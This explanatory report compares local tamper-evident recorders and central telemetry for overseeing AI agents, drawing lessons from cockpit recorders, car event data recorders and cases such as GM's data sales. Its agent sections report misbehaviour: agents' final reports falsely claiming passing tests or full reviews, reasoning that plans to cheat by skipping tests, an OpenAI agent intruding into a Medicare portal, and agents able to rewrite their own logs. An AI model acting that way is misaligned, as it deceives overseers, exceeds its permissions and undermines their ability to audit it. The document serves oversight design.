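# Local tamper-evident recorders and continuous telemetry for overseeing AI agents

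## Two ways to keep a record of what an AI agent did

A local recorder and continuous telemetry are two designs for keeping a record of what an AI agent did. A local recorder is a log on or beside the machine where the agent runs. It normally overwrites its oldest entries as it fills, and people read it only after something has gone wrong. The best-known example is an airliner's flight recorder. Continuous telemetry regularly sends data on an agent's activity to a central system that stores and examines it, as monitoring software on a company laptop does. Companies now leave agents to work for hours on real computer systems with nobody watching each step, so someone has to choose one of these designs or combine them.

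### Agents and their transcripts

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as running commands or sending messages. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In the paper's example, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The software around the model, usually called the harness or scaffold, puts the request, the descriptions of the available tools and any stored facts about the user, such as a home city, into a message list and passes it to the model. The model outputs a request to call the weather service. The harness makes the call, appends the result to the list and runs the model on the longer list. This time the model outputs a request to write to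 a file. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its limit on steps. The user then gets a final message and may never see the rest of the list.

That list, saved in order, is the transcript: the agent's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines the word in nearly the same way and separates the transcript from the outcome. An agent may tell the customer in its last message that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. So even with a complete transcript, some results have to be checked elsewhere.

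Some parts of a transcript are also more reliable than others. The harness logs the tool calls as it makes them, while the model writes the reasoning. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. They still want investigators to have it because it sometimes states the plan outright. During one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the written reasoning included a strategy for cheating by skipping the tests.

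### Why the agent's own report is not enough

People who delegate work to a coding agent mostly read the summary it writes at the end. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such summaries with the logs of real developers' sessions from a collection of 5,851. The median session had 59 actions and the median summary contained four claims, so large omissions were inevitable. On average, a summary mentioned about one action in eleven. Some claims also had no support in the logs, which matters more for oversight than the omissions. One summary included "All tests pass" when the log showed only text searches over the test files. Another listed a newly created pull request (a proposed change to shared code), but the log contained no command that would have created one.

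The summaries also drifted toward the agent's original plan. They tracked the log when the agent had followed its plan, but when it had departed furthest from the plan, they usually resembled the abandoned plan more than the work actually done. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about intent and could not identify the cause. Whatever the cause, the summaries are a poor place to look for departures from the plan, which an investigator would want to find.

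A controlled test supports this. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and planted defects in the files. They counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it reached the model. By that lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report misleadingly claimed a full review or omitted the gap. Reports that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% when the agent had touched every file. The jobs were long and designed to demand thoroughness, so these rates will not apply to every task. But complaints from ordinary users suggest that the problem extends well beyond the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents*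 (2026) classifies 10.3% of the complaints it studied as agents misreporting their own actions. In one, an agent reported a job done, but the user found that it had left one of 15 files unchanged.

In both studies that compared reports with logs, the researchers could catch the false claims only because the harness had kept a log that the model did not write. The capture point is the place where a system observes an event and records it. For oversight, it has to be outside the text that the model writes.

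### The choices inside each design

"Local" and "central" each cover several choices: where the records are stored, how long they are kept, who holds them, and who may read them and when. These choices can differ between records of the same piece of work, even within a single product. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's machine but sends prompts to a model on a server, so a session can leave records in both places. The table is based on *Data usage*, a page of the product's documentation.

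| Copy of the session | Where it sits | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local transcript | The user's disk, in plain text | 30 days by default, adjustable |
| Commercial customer's data | Anthropic | 30 days, or no retention for some enterprise customers |
| Consumer's data, with permission to use it for model improvement | Anthropic | 5 years |
| Consumer's data, without that permission | Anthropic | 30 days |
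| Transcript the user sends with feedback | Anthropic | 5 years |
| Transcript the user agrees to share after a survey | Anthropic | Up to 6 months |

The custodian holds the records and decides who may read them. On a laptop, the custodian may be the user whose conduct is in question, and on a server it may be the company whose model caused the harm. Access can be limited in either place. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes access ranging from summary statistics, through records without names, to records that identify the user. It also suggests varying how many records a reader can open, with the strictest setting releasing particular records only on request and for a compelling reason.

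Chan and colleagues point out that a central system can also check activity as it arrives and keep none of it, much as a chat filter can delete an abusive message without saving the conversation. Because the system must decide immediately, this approach works better for enforcing clear rules, such as a spending cap, than for detecting harms that emerge over months.

A record is tamper-evident if people can detect a later change to it, even if nothing prevented the change, as with a numbered paper seal on a box. It is tamper-resistant if it is difficult to change, as with the contents of a safe. Claude Code's local transcripts are neither. According to Anthropic's *claude directory* documentation page, they are unencrypted files protected only by the operating system's file permissions. The user can delete a project's transcripts with one command or set the program not to write them at all.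 Any other program running under the same account, including a command that the agent itself issues, could in principle edit them too unless a permission rule or a sandbox blocks it. This is not a defect, since the transcripts are meant to let people resume their sessions, but it makes them weak evidence of what the agent did. Making a log tamper-evident requires additional mechanisms, such as linking each entry to a digital fingerprint of the previous one (a hash chain) and giving an outsider a signed fingerprint of the whole log (a checkpoint).

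Machinery of that kind doesn't determine who runs the recorder. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares a log from the operator's own software to a logbook written by the crew. The crew can keep it honestly and make it tamper-evident, but readers still have to trust the crew. By contrast, people trust a flight recorder because a manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it.

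A central record also doesn't mean that anyone is looking at it. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's platform, describes traces that the platform records by default and that developers can inspect in a dashboard, though they may never open it. In 2026, one of OpenAI's own agents broke into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and reached non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays OpenAI's account, dates the access to 18 June and its discovery to mid-August, when staff reviewed earlier training and evaluation activity after a different incident. OpenAI must have had usable records of the intrusion, since a review of past activity uncovered it, but apparently nobody had checked them for an intrusion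 for about eight weeks.

### Four questions to ask of any record

Because the labels settle so little, it helps to put the same four questions to every system.

Privacy depends on who can read the log, because an agent with access to someone's files and mail produces a log that describes that person. Chan and colleagues argue that once agents stand in for people across many activities, information about the agents is nearly the same as information about their users. Removing names offers limited protection. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had pseudonymised or aggregated. Keeping the log on the device reduces the number of people who can read it, but the log can still contain sensitive information. For example, if a Claude Code session opens a file of passwords, the passwords go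 into the local transcript.

To assess the risk of tampering, we need to know who could alter or delete the record and whether anyone would be able to tell. Those who might tamper with it include the agent, its user, an intruder on the machine and the record's custodian. Moving a record off the device protects it from the first three once it arrives, but not from the custodian.

Detection latency is the time from a harmful act to the moment someone or something responsible notices it. A recorder that people open only after an incident cannot shorten this time, because a victim, a colleague or some other source must alert them first. Telemetry can shorten it if someone or something examines the data.

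A record's evidentiary value is what it could later prove to someone who does not trust its keeper. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. For instance, a log may include every command but omit the permissions that determined whether the agent was allowed to run it. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing agent that logs snapshots of each page. The snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a site's data policy in an earlier session. Their list of what to retain therefore includes not only the model's inputs and outputs but also timestamps, the exact model version, changes to the surrounding software, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it.

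### How far back a local record reaches

A local recorder usually has limited space. A ring buffer is storage of fixed size in which the newest record overwrites the oldest. How far back the surviving records reach is the retention window, and for a ring buffer it is

T = C / r

where C is the capacity and r is the rate at which the recorder writes. Evidence of an act survives only if someone freezes the recorder, meaning stops it from overwriting, within T of the act.

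The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a 10 GB buffer fills at 40 MB an hour while the agent works, eight hours a day. It holds 250 hours of activity, or about 31 working days. Suppose also that the delay between a harmful act and the freezing of the recorder is exponentially distributed with a mean m of 20 working days. In plain terms, an incident that is still undiscovered has the same chance of coming to light on each new day. The share of incidents that leave a record is then

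P = 1 − e^(−T/m) = 1 − e^(−31.25/20) ≈ 0.79

so about 79% leave evidence, and the buffer overwrites the other 21% before anyone thinks to look. Only the ratio T/m matters here. Doubling the storage to 20 GB raises the share to about 96%, and so does halving the average delay. Reaching 99% would take roughly 30 GB. Disk space is cheap, which suggests that a short retention window is often a choice about privacy or housekeeping more than a physical limit.

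The assumed mean delay of 20 working days implies a median of about 14 working days, or 19 calendar days. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual summary of the security firm's investigations, reports that intruders in computer networks went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11. The assumed delay is somewhat longer but of the same order, and freezing a recorder takes some time after detection. The assumed writing rate is somewhat high for plain text. Willison (2025) found 379 MB of Claude Code logs on one machine. If that was a month's worth, 10 GB would hold more than two years of logs. A recorder that also saved screenshots would fill much faster.

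The exponential assumption probably favors the ring buffer, because it treats every incident as equally easy to discover. Mandiant describes espionage groups and insiders who work to stay hidden for a long time. Incidents that someone is concealing will mostly be discovered after long delays, when the ring buffer has already overwritten their records. The window also depends on how fast the agent writes data. An agent that produces ten times its usual output, through a fault or otherwise, cuts the window from 31 working days to about three.

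Some systems delete records by age rather than size, and the same condition applies with T fixed in advance. Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 calendar days by default. With the same average delay of 20 working days (28 calendar days), a local transcript would still exist for about 66% of incidents.

Telemetry limits how long a record exists only on the device. If a machine uploads its log once an hour, the record of an act at a random moment stays on the device alone for half an hour on average, and an hour at most. After that, the central copy survives even if the local buffer is overwritten or the machine is damaged. Detection latency also includes the time until someone or something examines the uploaded record, which no upload schedule limits. In the Medicare case, that took about eight weeks. The 31-day buffer in the example would have overwritten the evidence by then, so OpenAI's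 stored records preserved something that a small local recorder would have lost, but they did not speed up the discovery until someone went back and read them.

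## Aircraft flight recorders

An airliner carries two crash-protected recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed, control positions and engine settings, usually several times a second. US rules require at least 88 of these measurements. The cockpit voice recorder stores sound from the pilots' headsets and from a microphone on the overhead panel, which also picks up alarms, clicking switches and engine noise. Both recorders overwrite their oldest data as they run. A flight data recorder has to keep at least the last 25 hours, but until recently a US voice recorder had to keep only the last two.

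Manufacturers seal a flight recorder's memory inside insulated steel or titanium and usually mount the unit in the tail, where it is most likely to survive a crash. It has to withstand an impact of 3,400 g and temperatures above 1,000 °C, and a beacon sends ultrasonic pings if the recorder sinks. Recorders take their input from sensors and microphones, so the record does not depend on the crew's account. Pilots can stop a recorder by pulling its circuit breaker, but they cannot rewrite what it already holds.

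After a US accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal investigator, usually takes the recorders to its own laboratory. If the NTSB is not involved, the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), may take them instead. The UK CAA's *CAT.GEN.MPA.195 Handling of flight recorder recordings*, a European rule that Britain has kept, requires the airline to preserve the original data for 60 days after an accident or serious incident, unless investigators direct otherwise.

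### Why pilots accepted the voice recorder

The voice recorders that US airliners began carrying in 1966 held 30 minutes of sound. Tape limited the recording time, but a short loop also suited pilots because the sound of an uneventful flight was soon recorded over. Edmund Boniface, a Lockheed engineer who patented an early cockpit recorder, had gone further in 1963 by adding a switch that let the pilot erase the tape after a safe landing.

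The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* gives pilots a second protection by barring the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio to the public. The agency must still publish the parts of the written transcript that it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. Under a later section of the Code, a judge may give the recording to a party suing over a crash only after reviewing it in private and finding that the available transcript would not give that party a fair trial. The judge must limit the recording's use to that case, and the court must seal any recording it admits as evidence.

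Other countries follow a looser standard from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, quotes the standard in *Use of flight recorders*. The standard requires the investigating state to reserve cockpit recordings for accident investigation unless a designated authority decides that disclosure outweighs the likely harm to the current and future investigations.

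The notes to the statute date the US ban on releasing cockpit audio to 1982 and a restatement of it to 1990. WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* traces the ban to the 1988 crash of Delta flight 1141. The crew had joked about flight attendants' dating habits "in case we crash", and the release of the audio humiliated them. The Delta crash could have prompted only the 1990 restatement.

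In 2026 the protection of cockpit audio failed in a way its designers had not foreseen. While investigating the crash of UPS flight 2976, the NTSB published spectrograms, which are images of the frequencies in a recording, to help identify a ringing sound. Members of the public used AI coding tools to turn the images back into approximate cockpit audio. According to WNYC, one of them needed about ten minutes. The NTSB temporarily took down its public files on all its investigations. An earlier IFALPA bulletin, *Access to CVR data for maintenance purposes*, had suggested spectrographic analysis as a way to check a recorder without disclosing the audio. Whether a summary or other derivative of an agent's log is safe to share likewise depends on the tools available to its readers.

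### Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, with eight minor injuries. The NTSB concluded in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) that four bolts had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft.

The cockpit audio of the flight was lost because the voice recorder kept running at the gate and recorded over it. Alaska Airlines' manual told crews to pull the recorders' circuit breakers as soon as possible after securing the aircraft, but nobody did. Two days later, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that maintenance staff had gone out for the recorder "right at about the two-hour mark", according to Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024).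 The final report implies that it ran well past that mark. The surviving audio began about 1 hour 20 minutes after the blowout and the recorder held at least two hours, so it must have run until at least about 3 hours 20 minutes after the blowout.

The flight data recorder still held about 68 hours of data, including the whole accident flight. These data, the damaged parts and the factory's records left little doubt about how the panel came off. But the NTSB could not work out why the captain and a flight attendant had repeatedly failed to reach each other over the interphone. Noise alone may have been the cause, or the equipment or procedures may have been at fault, and each cause would call for a different remedy.

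After the accident, Alaska gave dispatchers, flight operations staff and maintenance controllers some responsibility for saving cockpit audio. The NTSB thinks the accident recording would probably have been preserved if this had been in place at the time. Extra memory would give a busy crew more time to pull the recorder's circuit breaker before the audio is overwritten, but saving it would still depend on that one crew remembering to do so.

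Overwriting was already a familiar problem. The NTSB lists 22 of its investigations since October 2018, including this one, that were hampered by overwritten recordings. Ten were runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be, and most of the rest involved turbulence, hard landings or malfunctions. The NTSB notes that it learned of the event late in three cases. A catastrophic crash cuts the electrical power, which stops the recorder and preserves the last two hours of sound. After a near miss, the aircraft taxis to the gate with its power on and may soon take off again, so the recorder keeps running and can overwrite the event.

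A near miss at San Francisco in July 2017 led the NTSB to ask for longer recordings. An Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious the incident was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the approach. Investigators could reconstruct the flight path but had no direct evidence of what the pilots thought they were looking at.

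### From two hours to 25

Regulators have slowly increased how much audio cockpit voice recorders must keep before overwriting it. In 1999, Canada's transport accident investigator, the TSB, recommended that aircraft carrying both a flight data recorder and a voice recorder have two-hour voice recorders by 2005. By 2014, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, had cited frequent overwriting after accidents and serious incidents as a reason for change. ICAO adopted a 25-hour standard in 2016, but European rules still allowed 30-minute recorders on some older airliners until the end of 2018, according to the UK CAA's *CAT.IDE.A.185 Cockpit voice recorder*. Europe applied the 25-hour duration to large new aircraft from 2021.

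The US followed with a statute in 2024 and then an FAA regulation, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). The US dates below come from the FAA's August 2026 notice to operators, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*.

| Where | Aircraft | When 25 hours applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | Over 27,000 kg | Manufactured after 1 January 2021 |
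| US | New airliners, including most types with 30 or more seats | Manufactured on or after 16 May 2025 |
| US | Other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more, with 29 or fewer seats | Manufactured on or after 2 February 2027 |
| US | Lighter new aircraft that must carry a voice recorder | Manufactured on or after 2 February 2029 |
| US | Existing airliners | Refit by 16 May 2030 |

The FAA found that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one, so memory was no longer the obstacle to longer recordings. Refitting the existing fleet costs more, roughly $580 million for the equipment alone, because operators have to replace recorders that still work.

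Privacy was harder to settle. The FAA received 114 submissions on its proposal, and 37 commenters raised privacy. Pilots and their unions feared leaks, discipline and prosecution. Some expected crews to speak less freely, which is a safety risk because pilots catch each other's mistakes by talking. Others pointed out that a 25-hour recording would also include earlier flights unrelated to the incident.

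The FAA answered that its regulations already bar it from using these recordings to fine pilots or act against their licenses. This protects pilots, but only from the FAA. The agency has no control over what an airline does with the audio once it returns the recorder, and it told commenters to raise that concern with the operators. Extending the recordings from two hours to 25 therefore gave both investigators and airlines more of the employees' conversation to use, but with firm federal limits only on the investigators' use.

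### Reading the data when nothing has gone wrong

Airlines also read data from ordinary flights. They usually take it from a quick access recorder, a separate unit that receives much the same data as the crash-protected recorder. The quick access recorder can store more parameters, sometimes at higher rates, and staff can collect its data on a memory card or over a mobile network. It doesn't need crash protection because it is mainly used for flights that land safely.

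In a flight data monitoring programme, software compares each flight with set limits, such as a maximum speed or rate of descent near the ground. Analysts check what it flags, discard sensor errors and look for patterns by airport, aircraft type or procedure. ICAO requires airlines that operate aircraft above 27,000 kg to have these programmes. In the US they are largely voluntary. In *Install Crash Resistant Recorders*, the NTSB explains that it has asked the FAA to require them for charter and commuter operators.

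Monitoring can measure how often something goes slightly wrong, which crash investigation cannot do. Suppose, for illustration, that one landing in 1,000 is much too fast and that one in 1,000 of those ends in an accident. An airline with 250,000 landings a year would have an accident about every four years but 250 fast landings to study every year. It could see whether they cluster at one airport and whether new training reduces them. Monitoring can also expose a fault before it kills anyone. On a British Airways 747 bound for Bangkok, the elevators, which control the aircraft's pitch, moved without a command from the pilots. Data from the quick access recorder led Boeing to change a valve on all its 747s, and later helped investigators who suspected a similar valve in two fatal 737 crashes.

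Flight data can only reveal what the sensors measure, however. On the Alaska aircraft, the panel had been creeping upward by fractions of an inch over earlier flights. The quick access recorder held data from the last nine flights, but nothing on board measured the panel's position. Boeing engineers used the recorded vertical accelerations to estimate the loads that had let the panel move, but only after the accident, when they knew what to look for. An agent monitor that receives commands but not their effects on files has the same kind of limitation.

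Crews accept this monitoring because airlines restrict how the data is used. Typically, only a small team, often including a union representative, can link a flagged flight to a named pilot, while managers see trends. The FAA has committed not to use data from an approved programme for enforcement, except for criminal or deliberate acts. EASA lets airlines use data from the crash-protected recorder for monitoring too, if they meet similar conditions. Proposals for AI incident-reporting schemes borrow from this arrangement.

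Airlines routinely review flight data, but cockpit audio is treated much more strictly and stays closed unless there is a specific reason to listen to it. Under the UK CAA's *AMC1 CAT.GEN.MPA.195(f)(1) Handling of flight recorder recordings*, an airline that wants to use audio for safety work should have a written procedure, signed by the crew's representatives, that covers how it obtains every crew member's consent and who may listen.

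### Flight 370 and the case for sending data in flight

Data from both recorders and the quick access unit can be recovered only if someone reaches the aircraft. Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 while flying from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people aboard. Its satellite terminal kept exchanging brief automatic signals with a ground station for hours after controllers lost track of the flight. The signals carried no position, so investigators could narrow the aircraft's location only to a long arc across the southern Indian Ocean. By 2017, ships had searched 120,000 square kilometers of seabed without finding it. The aircraft was still missing, apart from debris that had washed ashore, when Claims Journal (2024) reported on the Alaska accident.

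Even an intact voice recorder might not have explained the disappearance, because it kept only the last two hours of sound and the aircraft had turned off its route about seven hours before its last signal. Regulators therefore moved toward longer recordings as well as better tracking.

Many commentators called for aircraft to stream their recorder data to the ground, but ICAO adopted narrower standards. Since November 2018, these have called for airlines to track large aircraft at least every 15 minutes over oceans. New large aircraft must also carry distress tracking, which transmits often enough to fix a position every minute once the aircraft is in trouble. Equipment on board starts the transmission when it detects, for instance, an extreme attitude or a total loss of thrust. ICAO first set this requirement to begin in 2021, then postponed it to 2025. The aim is to locate a crash within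 six nautical miles, which leaves an area of about 390 square kilometers to search. Flight 370 seems to have flown steadily for hours, so distress tracking might not have started until the fuel ran out, but searchers would still have known where to look.

ICAO probably stopped short of requiring full streaming because it would add cost to every flight and help in very few cases. Searchers recover the recorders after most crashes, and knowing the aircraft's position makes recovery more likely. The volume of data does not explain the decision, since a flight data recorder that writes 1,024 twelve-bit words a second produces about 5.5 MB an hour, less than many people use on a video call. Streaming also could not replace the protected recorder, because a satellite link can drop out when an aircraft rolls steeply or loses power. Live audio would reopen the privacy dispute and give pilots more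 reason to object, because copies would exist on the ground for every flight. ICAO does allow streaming as one way to meet its requirement that new aircraft designs offer some means of recovering recorder data promptly. Manufacturers can instead fit a recorder that ejects and floats.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

People learn quickly that an airliner has crashed, and the loss of power preserves the recording. When an agent copies files it should not have, there is no obvious sign, and the machine keeps running and overwriting its records. This is more like a near miss, after which the voice recorder keeps running and may erase the evidence before investigators hear of the event. A 25-hour recording is usually long enough in aviation, but in the Medicare case OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover what its agent had done. An agent's recorder would need to keep months of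 data, or be frozen by something other than a human complaint.

Tampering is also a smaller problem in a cockpit. Pilots are in danger themselves in a crash, so they rarely have any reason to stop a recorder beforehand. SilkAir flight 185 may be an exception. Both recorders stopped before it crashed in 1997, and US investigators thought someone had probably disconnected the voice recorder on purpose, though the Indonesian investigation did not settle the cause. Pilots who survive an incident may have more to gain from losing the audio, although nothing in the NTSB's account suggests such a motive in the Alaska case. But a pilot who tampers with a recorder can normally only leave a visible gap, whereas an agent with write access to its own log could leave a complete and plausible record that is false, which a fireproof box would not prevent.

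The division between data and audio carries over to agents better. An agent's tool calls are a little like flight data, and its conversation with the user is more like cockpit sound, so an overseer could check the first routinely and open the second only for cause. The division is less clean in software, because a tool call can contain the text of a private email. Limits are also harder to set. An airline can define "too fast" in advance because every landing resembles thousands of others. An agent may delete a thousand files because the user asked it to or because it made a mistake, and an overseer can't tell which from the count alone.

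## Event data recorders and connected cars

Many new cars have both a local recorder and a mobile connection to the manufacturer. The local recorder, called an event data recorder, is a small memory, usually in the air bag controller, that saves a few seconds of driving data when the car crashes. In some cars, the mobile connection sends data every few seconds during ordinary driving. After a crash, different parties can hold the two records, and different laws can apply to them.

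### How an event data recorder works

US law does not require cars to have event data recorders, but 49 CFR Part 563 sets standards for any that manufacturers choose to fit to light vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates in *Event Data Recorders* (2024) that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 have a recorder that meets these standards.

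While the car is running, the recorder copies readings such as speed, accelerator position and brake status into a ring buffer in temporary memory. The buffer holds enough data for one crash record. If there is no crash, the readings are lost when the power goes off.

The recorder triggers when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an air bag or similar restraint fires, whichever comes first. CustomsMobile reproduces the regulation with the full definition. That speed change is an average of about 1.5 g, while emergency braking on a dry road reaches roughly 1 g, so hard braking alone does not trigger the recorder.

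Once triggered, the recorder copies the buffer into permanent memory, along with measurements of the impact. Because a crash may cut off the battery, capacitors hold enough energy to finish the copying. One of the required data fields shows whether the file is complete. Under a provision that FindLaw reproduces, the recorder must lock the record against overwriting if an air bag has deployed. Records of lesser impacts don't have to be locked.

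An investigator reads the data with a tool that the manufacturer must make commercially available. Downloading leaves the original data on the recorder. The output also includes two counts of how many times the recorder had been powered up, one taken at the crash and one at the download. A large difference means that someone has repeatedly switched on the car or the recorder since the crash. This is only weak tamper evidence, because it shows that someone handled the recorder but not whether they changed its contents.

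The retention window can be as short as a few seconds because the trigger acts almost instantly, so the record only has to reach back to the causes of the crash.

The recorder keeps nothing unless the trigger fires, so it can miss serious harm. Suppose a 2,000 kg car hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 60 km/h and carries the pedestrian along. The car slows by 60 × 70 / 2,070, or about 2 km/h, which is a quarter of the threshold. The collision could be fatal and leave no record, because the trigger measures the shock to the car. An agent's recorder that froze only when the agent's own program crashed would likewise keep no record of harm to other people if the program kept running.

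### From 5 seconds to 20

NHTSA's original standard, from 2006, called for five seconds of pre-crash data at two readings a second. Researchers at Virginia Tech studied whether this was enough and found that recorders missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of run-off-road crashes. Using data from instrumented cars in everyday traffic, they estimated that 20 seconds would cover the driver's actions in 90% of cases, or 12.3 seconds if intersections were excluded. Intersections require longer recordings because a driver may slow, roll past a stop sign and cross several lanes before the impact.

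In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule requiring recorders to capture 20 seconds of data at ten readings a second, which raises the number of readings per crash from about 10 to about 200 for each measurement. The rule was to apply to cars built from September 2027, but NHTSA's 2026 amendment, also titled *Event Data Recorders*, postponed it. A quarter of each manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must now comply from 1 September 2028, half from 2029, three quarters from 2030 and all from 1 September 2031. Small-volume manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033.

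NHTSA estimates that the upgrade costs between $0.87 and $2.20 per vehicle. Suppliers pointed out that a longer record takes longer to save after the battery fails, which may call for larger capacitors and therefore a different circuit board and housing. Memory was a lesser obstacle, as with cockpit voice recorders. The manufacturers' trade association also warned that some companies might disable their recorders until they could redesign them. Part 563 would allow that, because it applies only to cars that have a recorder.

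### Ownership and anonymity

The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an event data recorder the property of the car's owner, or of the lessee if the car is leased. Other people may retrieve it only under listed exceptions, including the owner's consent, a court's authorization, emergency medical response, and traffic safety research that does not disclose the owner's identity. The data is also fairly impersonal, since Part 563 excludes audio and video from its definition of event data, and its tables of data elements do not include location or the time of day.

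The European Union instead tries to keep the owner's identity out of the record. Its General Safety Regulation of 2019 made recorders compulsory for new types of car from July 2022 and for all new cars from July 2024, and drivers cannot switch them off. The recorder must overwrite its own data in a closed loop. It may not store the last four digits of the vehicle identification number or anything else that would identify the individual car or its owner. National authorities may obtain the data only for accident research and analysis, where EU or national law allows it.

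An investigator who takes a recorder out of a wreck already knows whose car it was, so anonymity mainly protects people when authorities later pool or share the files. Anonymity also makes a file weaker evidence, because nothing in it identifies the car it came from. The investigator therefore needs separate records of who removed the recorder and who handled it afterwards.

Legal ownership does not stop tampering either. A group from the engineering association IEEE told NHTSA that outsiders could use a car's diagnostic port to copy or delete crash data. It proposed encrypted digital keys that would lock the record to everyone except the owner and others with a legal right to it. NHTSA declined to adopt the group's standard in its 2026 rule because the subject was outside the scope of the agency's proposal.

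### Recording who was driving

An event data recorder measures how the car moved, but it doesn't have to record whether a person or software was driving. UN Regulation 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping to have a second recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving. These cars steer and control their speed on certain roads, and the driver must take over when prompted. The second recorder logs the date, time, and reason each time the lane-keeping system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency maneuver. Investigators must also be able to establish which software version was running at the time.

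These entries are much sparser than crash data, but the system makes them on every trip, even without a collision. They can therefore settle a dispute over who had control at a given minute, though they contain little about how the car behaved. The United States has not adopted the requirement. In its 2026 rule, NHTSA treats the two recorders as separate systems and notes that it would need a new rulemaking if the United States voted for a global standard.

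Entries showing whether an automated driving system was on matter most when responsibility passes back and forth between the driver and the car. With a driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot, the driver is supposed to supervise throughout, so an entry confirming that it was on would not settle who was to blame. Similarly, when an AI agent asks its user for permission, a log can show that the user clicked "allow", but not that the user understood the command.

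### Driving data at General Motors

Connected cars send data for purposes such as navigation, emergency calls, repairs and product development. According to a complaint by US regulators, summarized in Insurance Journal (2025), the OnStar service that General Motors (GM) installed in most of its new cars after 2015 tracked speed, sharp turns, hard braking and seat belt use. It also recorded location, sometimes every three seconds, which is enough to show where someone lives, works and sees a doctor.

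The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced its case in January 2025. It alleged that GM had used a misleading enrollment process for OnStar and its Smart Driver feature, then sold drivers' location and driving data without their informed consent. Buyers included consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on individuals, and insurers could use the data to set drivers' rates. GM had told customers that Smart Driver would help them assess their own driving habits, according to the complaint as described in The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info*. The complaint said GM had captured the locations of 9 million people.

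GM responded that it had already discontinued Smart Driver and that its commitments went beyond existing law. It settled, so no court tested the allegations. The final order, as the FTC describes it, bars GM for five years from disclosing location or driver behavior data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from their cars, with some exceptions, such as sending a location to emergency services. Drivers can request a copy of their data or its deletion and, if their car has the technology, turn off precise location collection.

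The alleged misuse in the GM case required no break-in, because the custodian found a second use for data it already held. An event data recorder could not have supplied that data, because it discards ordinary driving data and does not need the car's location. The Driver Privacy Act did not help these drivers, since it covers what an event data recorder retains and not what the same car transmits. A company that streams its users' agent transcripts holds data at least as revealing, and the GM case suggests that drivers or users need limits on how the custodian may use their data, as well as security against intruders.

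### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective.

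After a collision, the car's Autopilot computer, which was separate from its event data recorder, assembled a much richer package of data that Tesla calls a snapshot. Electrek (2025), a news site that covers electric vehicles and was sharply critical of Tesla in this case, says the snapshot contained video, messages from the car's internal network and event data recorder readings. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car normally compresses the package and transmits it, and Tesla's system then unpacks it, indexes it and distributes the files across its servers. Tesla can then produce an "augmented" video showing what the car had detected and what it was planning to do.

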